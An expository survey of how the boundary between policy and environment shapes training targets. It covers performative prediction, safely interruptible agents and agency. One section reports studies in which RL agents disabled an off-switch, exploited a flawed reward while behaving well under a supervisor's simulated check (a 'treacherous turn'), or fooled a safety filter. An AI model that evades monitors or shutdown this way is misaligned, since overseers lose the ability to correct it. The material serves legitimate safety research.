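# How the boundary between policy and environment changes what training optimizes

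## Policy, environment and the boundary between them

Training in machine learning adjusts numbers inside a system until the system's outputs score well on some measure. The part that training changes is the policy. The rest, which training takes as given, is the environment. It includes the data, the people who act on the outputs and often the program that does the scoring. Where the boundary lies is partly a choice, and the choice matters when the environment reacts to the policy. Training the same software on the same measure can then produce different policies, depending on whether training takes the reaction into account. Statisticians, reinforcement-learning researchers and philosophers of agency have all studied this problem, mostly using different terms.

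### One forecast, divided two ways

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a navigation service and a crowd leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. The service forecasts that a small country road will be fastest, which is correct for the traffic before anyone reads the forecast. Many drivers then follow the advice and jam the country road.

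One can treat the traffic in this system as given, the way a weather forecaster treats rain. A good forecast then matches the recorded traffic. One can also treat traffic as a response to the forecast. In that case, the way drivers react is fixed, but the traffic changes whenever the forecast does.

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) gives a model of this that is small enough to work through by hand. There are two roads, A and B, and the service announces a probability q that A will be the less busy one. Let P be the true probability once drivers have reacted. Suppose that A would be the less busy road 80% of the time if the forecast had no influence, and that each percentage point added to q lowers P by half a point. The paper's equations then give P = 0.9 − 0.5q.

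Suppose a service assumes that its announcements don't affect traffic. Using old records, it announces a figure of 80% for route A. Drivers crowd onto A, and the true figure drops to 50%. The service retrains on the new records and announces 50%, which raises the true figure to 65%. Announcing 65% then lowers it to 57.5%, and announcing 57.5% raises it to 61.25%. The swings shrink until the service settles at 60%, where the announced and true figures match and retraining changes nothing.

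A service that treats traffic as a response to its forecast would score each possible announcement on the traffic it produces and keep the one with the lowest average squared error. That announcement is 57.5%, which makes the true probability 61.25%, whereas announcing 60% would be exactly right. The less accurate forecast scores better because the expected squared error equals (q − P)² + P(1 − P), where q is the announced probability and P is the true one. The first term is the forecast's own error, and the second is the randomness of the outcome, which peaks when the roads are evenly matched. Announcing a little less than 60% keeps some drivers off A, so A is the quieter road slightly more often and the outcome is easier to predict. This only reduces the loss from 0.24 to 0.23875, but a procedure that minimizes loss will still choose it.

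### The basic vocabulary

A policy is a rule from inputs (the hour, road closures, the weather) to outputs (an announced probability). Its parameters, written θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine the rule. A loss, such as squared error, is a number that measures how bad an output turned out to be. Most modern training uses gradient descent, which repeats two steps. It computes the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss would change with a slight change in each parameter, and then moves the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the loss.

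In supervised learning, the policy trains on examples with known answers, such as past evenings with a record of which road was quieter. The textbook version assumes that the examples come from a fixed source that the policy cannot affect. In reinforcement learning, the policy's outputs are actions, which can affect the environment. The policy picks an action based on the environment's current state, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one run of this exchange from a start to a reset, like a game of chess. How one episode ends does not affect how the next begins.

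The traffic forecast is supervised learning if one looks at the records. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that one can also read it as a simple reinforcement-learning problem, in which the action is choosing a model to deploy and the reward comes from that model's score on the data that follow.

In their 2018 textbook, a standard introduction to reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto assign to the environment anything that the agent, their word for the learner and decision maker, cannot change arbitrarily (chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes"). A robot's motors and sensors are therefore outside the agent, even though they are in the robot's body. The computation of reward is also outside the agent, because the reward defines the task. This is a convention for setting up the problem, and it does not settle whether a particular program can in fact change its own reward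 computation. Because the boundary marks only the limit of the agent's control, an agent may know exactly how its rewards are computed.

Sutton and Barto also allow different boundaries for different purposes. In an exercise about driving, they ask whether the actions are movements of the steering wheel and pedals, tire torques, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one.

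### Direct and indirect terms

A single formula covers both versions of the traffic service. Let E(θ) be the environment's response to a policy with parameters θ, and let F be the score, which depends on the policy and on that response. Performance is then

J(θ) = F(θ, E(θ)).

The parameters enter twice, once through the policy and once through the response. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope of J therefore has two parts:

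dJ/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂E) · (dE/dθ).

The direct term, ∂F/∂θ, is the change in the score when the policy changes and the environment stays fixed. The rest is the indirect term, which is how much the score depends on the environment multiplied by how much the environment changes when the policy does. Mathematically, moving the boundary only changes whether we drop the indirect term, by treating the environment as given, or keep it, by treating the environment as a response to the policy.

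In the two-road model, the announcement q corresponds to θ and the truth P corresponds to E. The direct term is 2(q − P), and the indirect term is q − 0.5. At q = 60%, the direct term is zero, so a procedure that uses only this term stops there. The indirect term at that point is 0.1, so lowering q would still reduce the loss. At q = 57.5%, the direct term is −0.075 and the indirect term is +0.075, so they cancel and a procedure that uses both terms stops there.

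With the direct term alone, each update improves the policy against the current environment. The environment then reacts, and the next update starts from the new situation. If this process converges, it reaches an equilibrium, where the policy is the best response to the environment it has produced. But no update compared the policy with other policies *together with* the environments they would have produced. The indirect term adds this comparison. With both terms, training converges only where no small change to the policy would improve the score once the environment's reaction is included, and the best such point is the optimum. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020), which founded this line of research, calls a model at the equilibrium performatively stable and a model at the optimum performatively optimal.

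*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the gradient into direct and indirect terms. It gives an example in which the loss is θ times a data value z, and the average of z is a₁θ + a₀. The direct term is then a₁θ + a₀ and the indirect term is a₁θ. If gradient descent using only the direct term converges, it ends at θ = −a₀/a₁, twice the optimal value of −a₀/(2a₁).

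But the gap can also vanish when the environment reacts strongly, because the indirect term is a product and is zero if either factor is. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, model a forecast of trip times. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes on a dry day, rain adds 12, and each minute the forecast goes above 30 deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. On a rainy day, a forecast of 42 minutes is wrong because the trip then takes 36, but a forecast of 38 is exactly right. That forecast has zero loss, which no influence over the traffic could improve, so the equilibrium and the optimum coincide. The two-road model behaves differently because the outcome there stays partly random even when the forecast is accurate, and a shift in traffic can reduce that randomness.

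The length of an episode also determines how much of the environment's reaction to the policy affects the loss. Tsoy and colleagues consider a service that updates its forecasts faster than drivers can adapt. If the service is scored on one round, its best forecast is the accurate one, because drivers react too late to affect the loss. When a second round is included, the best first forecast is generally inaccurate, because it shapes the traffic on which the service makes its second forecast.

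### Training targets and learned goals

The optimization target is the quantity or equilibrium toward which the updates move the parameters, whereas a goal, if the trained model has one, is something the model itself pursues when it runs. Training arrived at the announcement of 57.5% because of its effect on traffic, but nothing in the mathematics implies that the service wants predictable roads. Its policy could be a single stored number, with no representation of drivers, and it would keep announcing 57.5% even if drivers stopped reacting.

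A more capable model might come to represent the drivers and choose its announcements for their effect on traffic. If such a model were moved to a city where drivers react differently, it could adjust its announcements and keep steering traffic, while the stored number would simply be wrong. The target alone does not determine which of these a training run produces. Most of the published results on the boundary concern the target. They show where updates lead under stated assumptions, but not what the trained model is trying to do, if anything.

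### Is the boundary a free choice?

Whether a system has goals at all may depend on where one draws the boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can be said to have agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about what counts as what. They define an agent by four properties, taken largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each property requires such a commitment.

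The agent must be an individual, with a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of the person's equipment for acting and observing, or another object in the world. Anna Harutyunyan observes in her 2020 note *What Is an Agent?* that one could plausibly draw the boundary with the stick inside or outside. Similarly, a software agent could include every layer of a neural network and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Nan Jiang that this choice can change quantities such as the optimal policy.

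The agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to meet this requirement, unlike a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, but a formal test depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model. The agent must have a goal, but any behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. Finally, the agent must adapt. A fixed rule that maps states to actions adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires responding differently to the same input.

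The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues neither formally define a frame nor prove the general claim. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points to a more basic gap, repeating a complaint from Harutyunyan's note that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. The paper lists the boundary between agent and environment among the questions that a model of the agent could help clarify.

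Some boundaries may be better than others, in which case Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choice arbitrary. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group of components as one agent when this is useful, meaning that treating the group as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Anything is an agent with respect to a constant utility, but that description predicts nothing, and the paper sets it aside as trivial. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, proposes an experimental criterion, under which agents are systems that adapt their behavior when the way their actions influence the world changes. The stored 57.5% is not an agent by this criterion. Others want the system itself to determine the boundary. Barandiaran's group, as described in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*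 (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026), required an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, because otherwise an outside agent would have to do so, something would then have to distinguish that agent from its own surroundings, and so on without end.

The objection is strong against the word "arbitrary" but much weaker against frame-dependence. Abel and colleagues accept that predictive power might be a good principle for choosing a frame, but leave the choice of principle open. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test is relative to a choice of variables. More than one boundary may also be useful. Jørgensen and colleagues analyze actor-critic systems, a common design in which an actor chooses actions to raise the reward that a critic predicts, while the critic learns to predict accurately. Neither part maximizes the actual reward, yet the pair behaves as though it did. If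 the boundary encloses only the actor, the apparent goal is a high prediction, while if it encloses both parts, the apparent goal is reward, and both descriptions are informative.

For a training procedure, though, much less depends on the observer. The update rule either includes the indirect term or omits it, whatever anyone calls the agent. Changing the gradient would move the navigation service's forecast from 60% to 57.5%, but relabeling the drivers as part of the service would not.

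## When something alters the agent's actions

A policy rarely interacts with the world directly. Software may shrink a camera image before the policy receives it, and a safety system may replace the action the policy chose. Designers can treat each such step as part of the policy or part of the environment. This choice often changes only the theory when the step processes inputs, but when the step alters actions, the choice can determine whether a robot learns to avoid its supervisor.

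### Processing the inputs

Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate an action-value function, Q(s, a), which gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. Q* is this function for an agent that acts optimally from then on. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, argues that Q* depends on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, although textbooks treat it as a fixed property of the problem. In his example, a program learns video games from screen images, which it first reduces to a lower resolution. The states are the small images if the reduction belongs to the environment, and the full-size images if it belongs to the agent. Several full-size images may shrink to the same small one, so Q* is generally different in the two cases.

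His smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B. The only action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell A from B, so its only possible estimate of the action's value is 0.5. If the blurring of A and B is part of the environment, there is a single situation with a random reward, and 0.5 is correct. If the blurring is part of the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong in both situations. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first description but only −0.5 under the second, although the learner does the same thing either way.

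The optimal policy can change too. Jiang's example amounts to guessing a coin flip. The agent's early moves set the probability p, between 0.5 and 1, that the coin lands heads, and the agent earns 1 for naming the right side. An agent that can see the coin always earns 1, so it has no reason to influence p. An agent that cannot see the coin should say heads and use its early moves to raise p. Demonstrations by the first agent can therefore be useless to the second.

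To get around this, Jiang analyzes Fitted Q-Iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly fits an estimate of Q to a fixed set of recorded steps. The algorithm uses states only to compute the estimate's outputs, which are the same wherever one draws the boundary. Jiang states his assumptions in terms of those outputs too. He requires that the learner's set of possible estimates contain one that is right on average over the situations its policies can produce, though not necessarily in every state, and that least-squares fitting can identify it. If the data also cover those situations well, he recovers a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the policy based on that estimate. In the A-and-B problem the bound is exactly 0.5. The comparison is only with policies the learner can express, not with the best policy for an agent that sees everything.

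### A robot and its supervisor

Jiang holds the learner fixed, so moving the boundary changes only the analysis. When something overrides the agent's actions, the designer's choice of boundary can also change the learning rule.

Suppose a robot can take a short route with a reward of 10 or a long route with a reward of 8. On the short route, a supervisor stops the robot half the time, and it then gets no reward. If the supervisor counts as part of the environment, the short route has an expected reward of 5, so the robot takes the long route and avoids supervision. If the calculation leaves out the stops, the short route's expected reward is 10, so the robot takes it and accepts the stops, although it then earns only 5 on average.

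*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar case. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a human then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The shutdowns are meant to protect the robot, but they also give it a reason to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment.

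At the halfway point of the short route, the robot has two actions, going on (worth 10) and stopping (worth 0). The supervisor sometimes replaces the first with the second, but the robot records the action it carried out, so its estimates for both actions are correct. Algorithms differ in how they value reaching the halfway point. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, which is 10. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the value of the next action carried out, which is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5. The robot therefore takes the short route with Q-learning and the long one with Sarsa.

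The result depends on which action the robot logs. If it logged the action it had *requested*, "go on" would average 5, and Q-learning would choose the long route as well.

Exploration noise works the same way. Learners often make random moves to explore, and near a cliff such a move can send them over the edge. Q-learning values a path along the edge as if the random moves would stop, whereas Sarsa includes the resulting falls in its estimates and tends to learn a path farther from the edge.

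Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, its policy approaches the one that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa lacks it. A small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible: their version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the update from the uninterrupted policy. The proofs require enough exploration, and an interruption that always occurs at the same place could keep the agent from learning what lies beyond it. The probability of interruption therefore has to start below 1 and rise toward 1 slowly.

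### Four learning rules

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalize this. The usual model of a reinforcement-learning problem, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ, which gives later rewards less weight. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. This model covers changes to actions caused by supervisors, broken motors and exploration noise. P_A may depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers an overseer who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

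Without modifications, several standard objectives lead to the same optimal behavior. With them, the objectives come apart. The simplest is reward maximization, which picks the policy with the highest total reward once all modifications have had their effect. The others build up action values step by step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the next state).

They differ in how they value the next state:

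- Bellman optimality takes the highest Q available there.
- The virtual policy value averages Q over actions drawn from the policy π.
- The empirical policy value averages Q over actions drawn from P_A, after any modification.

P_A does not appear in the Bellman or virtual equations. A policy that satisfies either of them is therefore optimal for a world without overrides, even if all the training data came from a world with them. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the Bellman solution and that "Virtual Sarsa", which uses the virtual policy value, converges to the same policy. "Empirical Sarsa" converges to the empirical solution if there is one, but some problems have none. The resulting policy accounts for overrides at later steps but not for an override of the current action. Evolution strategies, which try variants of a whole policy and keep those that score well,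 aim to maximize reward directly.

The convergence proofs assume that the learner stores a separate number for every state-action pair and tries each pair infinitely often. An override can violate the second assumption by blocking some actions altogether.

### What the agents learned

Langlois and Everitt built a small test in which the supervisor relies on an imperfect simulation. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. In simulation, the agent gets 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it gets 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3.

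They also used two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017), one of them on a smaller grid. In one, a supervisor may halt the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off-switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on the way for a small reward, but many of its moves after that are random.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Disables off-switch? | Drinks whisky? |
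|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | Yes | No |

The simulation results were the same in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept exploiting the flaw openly and getting caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until the stakes are high enough. They say the low-scoring agents are arguably preferable, since their failures make the faulty reward obvious.

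The off-switch results were less clean, with individual Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuating between strategies late in training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate. But the pattern across both gridworlds fits the theory. The agents that left the off-switch alone also drank the whisky, because they did not account for later changes to their actions, whether from a supervisor or from their own impairment.

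This kind of evasion also occurs outside toy problems. Langlois and Everitt cite earlier work by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned safety filter. More recently, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, Anthropic modified a monitor in its riskier training environments so that training would not reward evading the monitor.

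### Why on-policy versus off-policy is the wrong test

An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, while an off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy while following another. Leike and colleagues used this difference to explain their off-switch results. When a supervisor sometimes picks the actions, the interruptions affect the estimates of Sarsa, which is on-policy, but not those of Q-learning, which is off-policy.

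Virtual Sarsa is an exception to this rule. It draws the next action from its own current policy, as on-policy methods do, yet it learns the same policy as Q-learning. The result depends on whether the update uses the next action from before or after the override. Without an override the two actions are the same, so a programmer can't tell from the name "Sarsa" which one to use.

Virtual Sarsa is arguably off-policy, because the policy it evaluates is not the one that produced the data. The rule would then hold for this pair, but not for Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies. Both are on-policy, but in the simulation test only the evolution strategy learned to change its simulated behavior to get past the supervisor.

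### Time limits and safety filters

In most training runs, a time limit interrupts the agent. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, placed an agent on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and the episode ended after three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stayed put. Another agent, whose update treated the cutoff as external to the task and added an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, headed for the more rewarding goal. A standard agent, which had neither feature, headed for the nearest goal even when it was out of reach.

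With a simulated one-legged robot, the time-aware agent learned to dive forward just before the cutoff. An agent that treated the cutoff as external learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though its training episodes lasted only 200. In widely used software, designers now make this choice explicitly. *Gymnasium* (2024) distinguishes "termination", after which there is no more reward, from "truncation", after which the learner should estimate the reward it would have earned had the episode continued.

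Training can still account for an override that is treated as part of the policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They compare treating the filter as part of the environment with building it into the policy and computing gradients through it. Both methods account for the filter's effects, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same for both.

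Learning can still differ depending on whether the filter is part of the policy or the environment. If a filter caps a vehicle's speed at 50, requests for 70 and 90 have the same result, so a slightly lower request brings no improvement. When the filter is inside the policy, the gradient in that direction is exactly zero. When it is in the environment, the agent has to learn from data that the two requests are equivalent, and errors in its estimates can leave a nonzero gradient that helps it learn. In tests with an algorithm that always picks the same action in a given state, the environment version did clearly better on three of four control tasks. With extra penalty terms, the policy version matched or beat it but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For another algorithm, which chooses actions at random and estimates values only for states, the two versions made identical updates.

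A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter has to correct an action. This is sensible when the filter enforces a speed limit, but when a human supervisor makes the corrections, the penalty would give the agent a further reason to avoid supervision.

### The cost of indifference

An agent that leaves interruptions out of its calculations has no reason to prepare for them. Suppose the robot on the short route carries glass. If the supervisor stops the robot, the glass breaks and the reward falls by 6. Securing the load beforehand prevents this but lowers the reward by 1. A robot that disregards the stops expects 10 with the glass loose and 9 with it secured, so it leaves the glass loose. With the stops included, it averages 2 instead of the 4 it would have averaged by securing the load.

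Carey and Everitt (2023) make a general form of this objection in *Human Control*. They classify safe interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference, which removes an agent's incentive to influence whether humans shut it down. Such an agent need not maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown, ensure it receives the right instruction, or avoid creating other agents that resist shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong themselves note that a robot scheduled to stop every night at 2 a.m. should plan for it, and that this may need a completely different solution.

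Carey and Everitt describe a later proposal, causal indifference, in which the agent prepares for every instruction without trying to influence which one it gets. In the glass example, one could score every plan as though the supervisor stopped the robot half the time, whichever route it took. With a secured load, the short route then averages 4 and the long route averages 3, so the robot accepts supervision and protects the glass. However, this agent would have no incentive to keep its supervisor properly informed.

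Designers can also treat different types of intervention differently. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it recorded the action it had requested, because the drunken stumbling would then count as part of the environment. The same learner could keep recording the executed action when a supervisor steps in, and so leave the off-switch alone. But designers have to know in advance which changes are supervision and which are damage. The method also works only if the override depends solely on what the policy does in the current state, which rules out a supervisor who first tests the policy in simulation.

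## Models that change the data they are trained on

Using a forecasting model can change the data it trains on next, even though the model takes no actions that a supervisor could override. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a high risk of default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe US school districts that forecast which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. When the help works, the forecasts turn out to be wrong. In both cases, the data depend partly on the policy.

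### Can a public forecast come true?

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed for prices, and Herbert Simon for elections, that a public forecast can still come true.

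Their argument uses a function R that gives the outcome for each forecast, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. On a graph of R, the forecast equals the outcome along the diagonal. Because outcomes stay between 0 and 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at a forecast of 0 and ends on or below it at a forecast of 1. If R has no jumps, the curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true once published. In the two-road model, they meet at 60%.

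The theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it is the best one to publish. Machine learning is more complicated because a model makes separate forecasts for many people, who may change the features it relies on as well as their outcomes. The model may also be too simple to be right about everyone.

### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* describes the feedback with a distribution map, D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The map covers any mechanism, from drivers changing routes to applicants gaming a credit score, but deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before.

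Let Risk(θ, D(θ′)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model θ′ produces. The equilibrium and the optimum from the two-road model then have general definitions:

- stable: θ_S minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ
- optimal: θ_O minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

In the first line the data stay fixed while θ varies. In the second they change along with θ.

One can picture a table of losses with a row for each model and a column for the data each model produces. The diagonal cells show how each model does on its own data. A model is stable if its diagonal cell is the lowest in its column, and optimal if that cell is the lowest on the diagonal. Another model might still do better on the optimal model's data.

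This makes stability much easier to check than optimality. A bank can collect data under its current model, fit a new model to them and see whether the new one does better on the same data. If it doesn't, the current model is stable. To check optimality, the bank would have to know the diagonal cells for models it has never deployed.

### The population as a player

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches the two solutions with two ideas from game theory. One is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. A stable model is a Nash equilibrium if we treat the learner and the population as players, because the model is the best choice for the current data and the data are the population's response to that model.

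In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice and the other then responds. The leader can anticipate the response and choose accordingly. An optimal model is the leader's best choice in such a game.

When a bank announces a rule for scoring loan applicants, applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines whenever a better score is worth the effort or expense. Researchers call this strategic classification. A bank acting as leader anticipates these changes when it picks its rule. A bank that only retrains picks the best rule for applicants' current features, and the applicants then adjust again.

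The comparison with Stackelberg games is looser when the population has no clear preferences. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) draws it by treating the data as a best response under "some unspecified utility function". The definitions of stability and optimality require only the map D, not a utility function.

### A coin that depends on its forecast

*Performative Prediction* illustrates the difference with a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts the probability of heads as 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the outcome.

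A stable forecast has to equal the true chance, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). For the optimal forecast, the formula for expected squared error from the two-road model gives

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

The table below gives the results for μ = 0.075, ε = 0.25 and x = +1. The first row is for a model fitted to data collected before anyone published a forecast.

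| Model | Forecast | True chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 57.5% | 59.4% | 0.2416 |
| Stable | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Optimal | 65% | 61.25% | 0.23875 |

As in the two-road model, the forecast with the lowest loss is inaccurate, here by 3.75 percentage points. The gap between the stable and optimal forecasts widens quickly as the forecast's influence on the coin, ε, grows. At ε = 0.4, the stable model forecasts 62.5%, which matches the coin's true chance, while the optimal model forecasts 87.5% when the true chance is 72.5%.

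With μ = 0.15 and a negative influence of ε = −0.5, the same formulas give the 60% and 57.5% found earlier for the two-road model. The optimal model makes the outcome less random by exaggerating when forecasts tend to fulfill themselves and understating when they tend to defeat themselves.

### When retraining converges

For the coin with ε = 0.25, each round of retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. The forecasts are 57.5%, 59.4%, 59.8% and so on, approaching 60%. Each round reduces the remaining distance to a quarter of its previous size.

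Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version that depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The smoothness, β, limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data change by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is high, a small change in the data can't move the best model far.

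The three combine into one ratio, ρ = εβ/γ. Retraining two different models, each on its own data, leaves them at most ρ times as far apart as before. When ρ is below 1, repeated retraining therefore converges to a single stable model from any starting point. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance between the two models to less than a thousandth of what it was.

Retraining may not converge if any of the assumptions fails. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deployment makes y a small positive multiple of θ. Because this loss has no curvature, retraining moves θ back and forth between −1 and 1, however weakly the model influences the data. A jump in how the data respond to the model can also mean that no stable model exists. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one-half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

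Such jumps occur wherever people act on a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff below which the schools intervene.

### How far apart are the two solutions?

Perdomo and colleagues also show that every stable model is within 2L_zε/γ of every optimal one, where L_z is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. Retraining therefore brings the model close to the optimum when influence is weak and the loss is steeply curved. The bound can be too loose to be useful, so it does not always show that stability is a good substitute for optimality.

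*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the stable model is the worst one possible. In a numerical version, θ ranges from −10 to 10, deploying θ produces data z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining sets θ equal to the latest z, so θ shrinks by a quarter each round and converges to 0. But a model's loss on the data it produces is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0, where it is 0, and lowest at either end of the range, where it is −25. Here ρ is 0.75, so the convergence theorem holds and retraining always converges to the worst model. The distance bound is 15, which rules out no models because every allowed θ is within 10 of zero.

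Miller and colleagues show that, under an additional condition on D, the loss that models incur on their own data is guaranteed to be convex, or bowl-shaped, only when ρ is at most 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, retraining still converges, but it may converge to a maximum of this loss. The same two thresholds appear in the coin formulas, where the denominators 1 − 2ε and 1 − ε reach zero at ε = 1/2 and ε = 1 respectively. For some simple kinds of influence, such as a forecast that shifts an election margin by a fixed amount per point, the loss can remain convex however strong the influence is.

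A learner that settles at a stable point worse than the optimum loses the difference in every round. Its total shortfall therefore grows in proportion to time, as *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* notes.

### Stability under strong influence

When ρ is above 1 and D has no jumps, a stable model still exists under mild conditions, but Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which researchers don't expect an efficient algorithm. The problem is this hard even when ρ is barely above 1, if one wants high accuracy, and even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that any method that learns about the problem through retraining steps needs exponentially many of them in the worst case.

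Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by letting the learner choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. They show that if an algorithm's average regret per round falls to zero, an equal mixture of the models it deployed becomes stable, no matter how the population reacts. Many ordinary methods meet this condition, including gradient descent and retraining on all past data.

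In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one-half and 0 otherwise. A learner that retrains on all past outcomes forecasts their average. When that average is below one-half, the next outcome is 1, which raises the average. Otherwise the next outcome is 0, which lowers it. The forecasts therefore converge to one-half, about half the outcomes are 1, and no fixed forecast does better than one-half on such data.

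But this stability is weaker than the original kind. Each forecast of 0.49 is followed by a 1, so every model in the mixture is badly wrong about the data it alone produces. The guarantee is only that replacing the whole mixture with a single model would not be an improvement. It does not rule out improving one of the models in the mixture.

Finding a good mixture can also require many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, a second paper by Farina and Perdomo (2026), gives the example of a large social media platform, which may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The paper presents an algorithm that repeatedly cuts the space of candidate models in two and needs roughly d·log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and τ is the allowed error. For ten parameters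 and an error of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, compared with about a million under the general guarantee for online algorithms.

A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case at high accuracy. The result is more useful for a credit score with a dozen inputs than for a neural network with billions of parameters, because the number grows with d. When ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model, which connects the new notion of stability to the old one.

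### What retraining preserves

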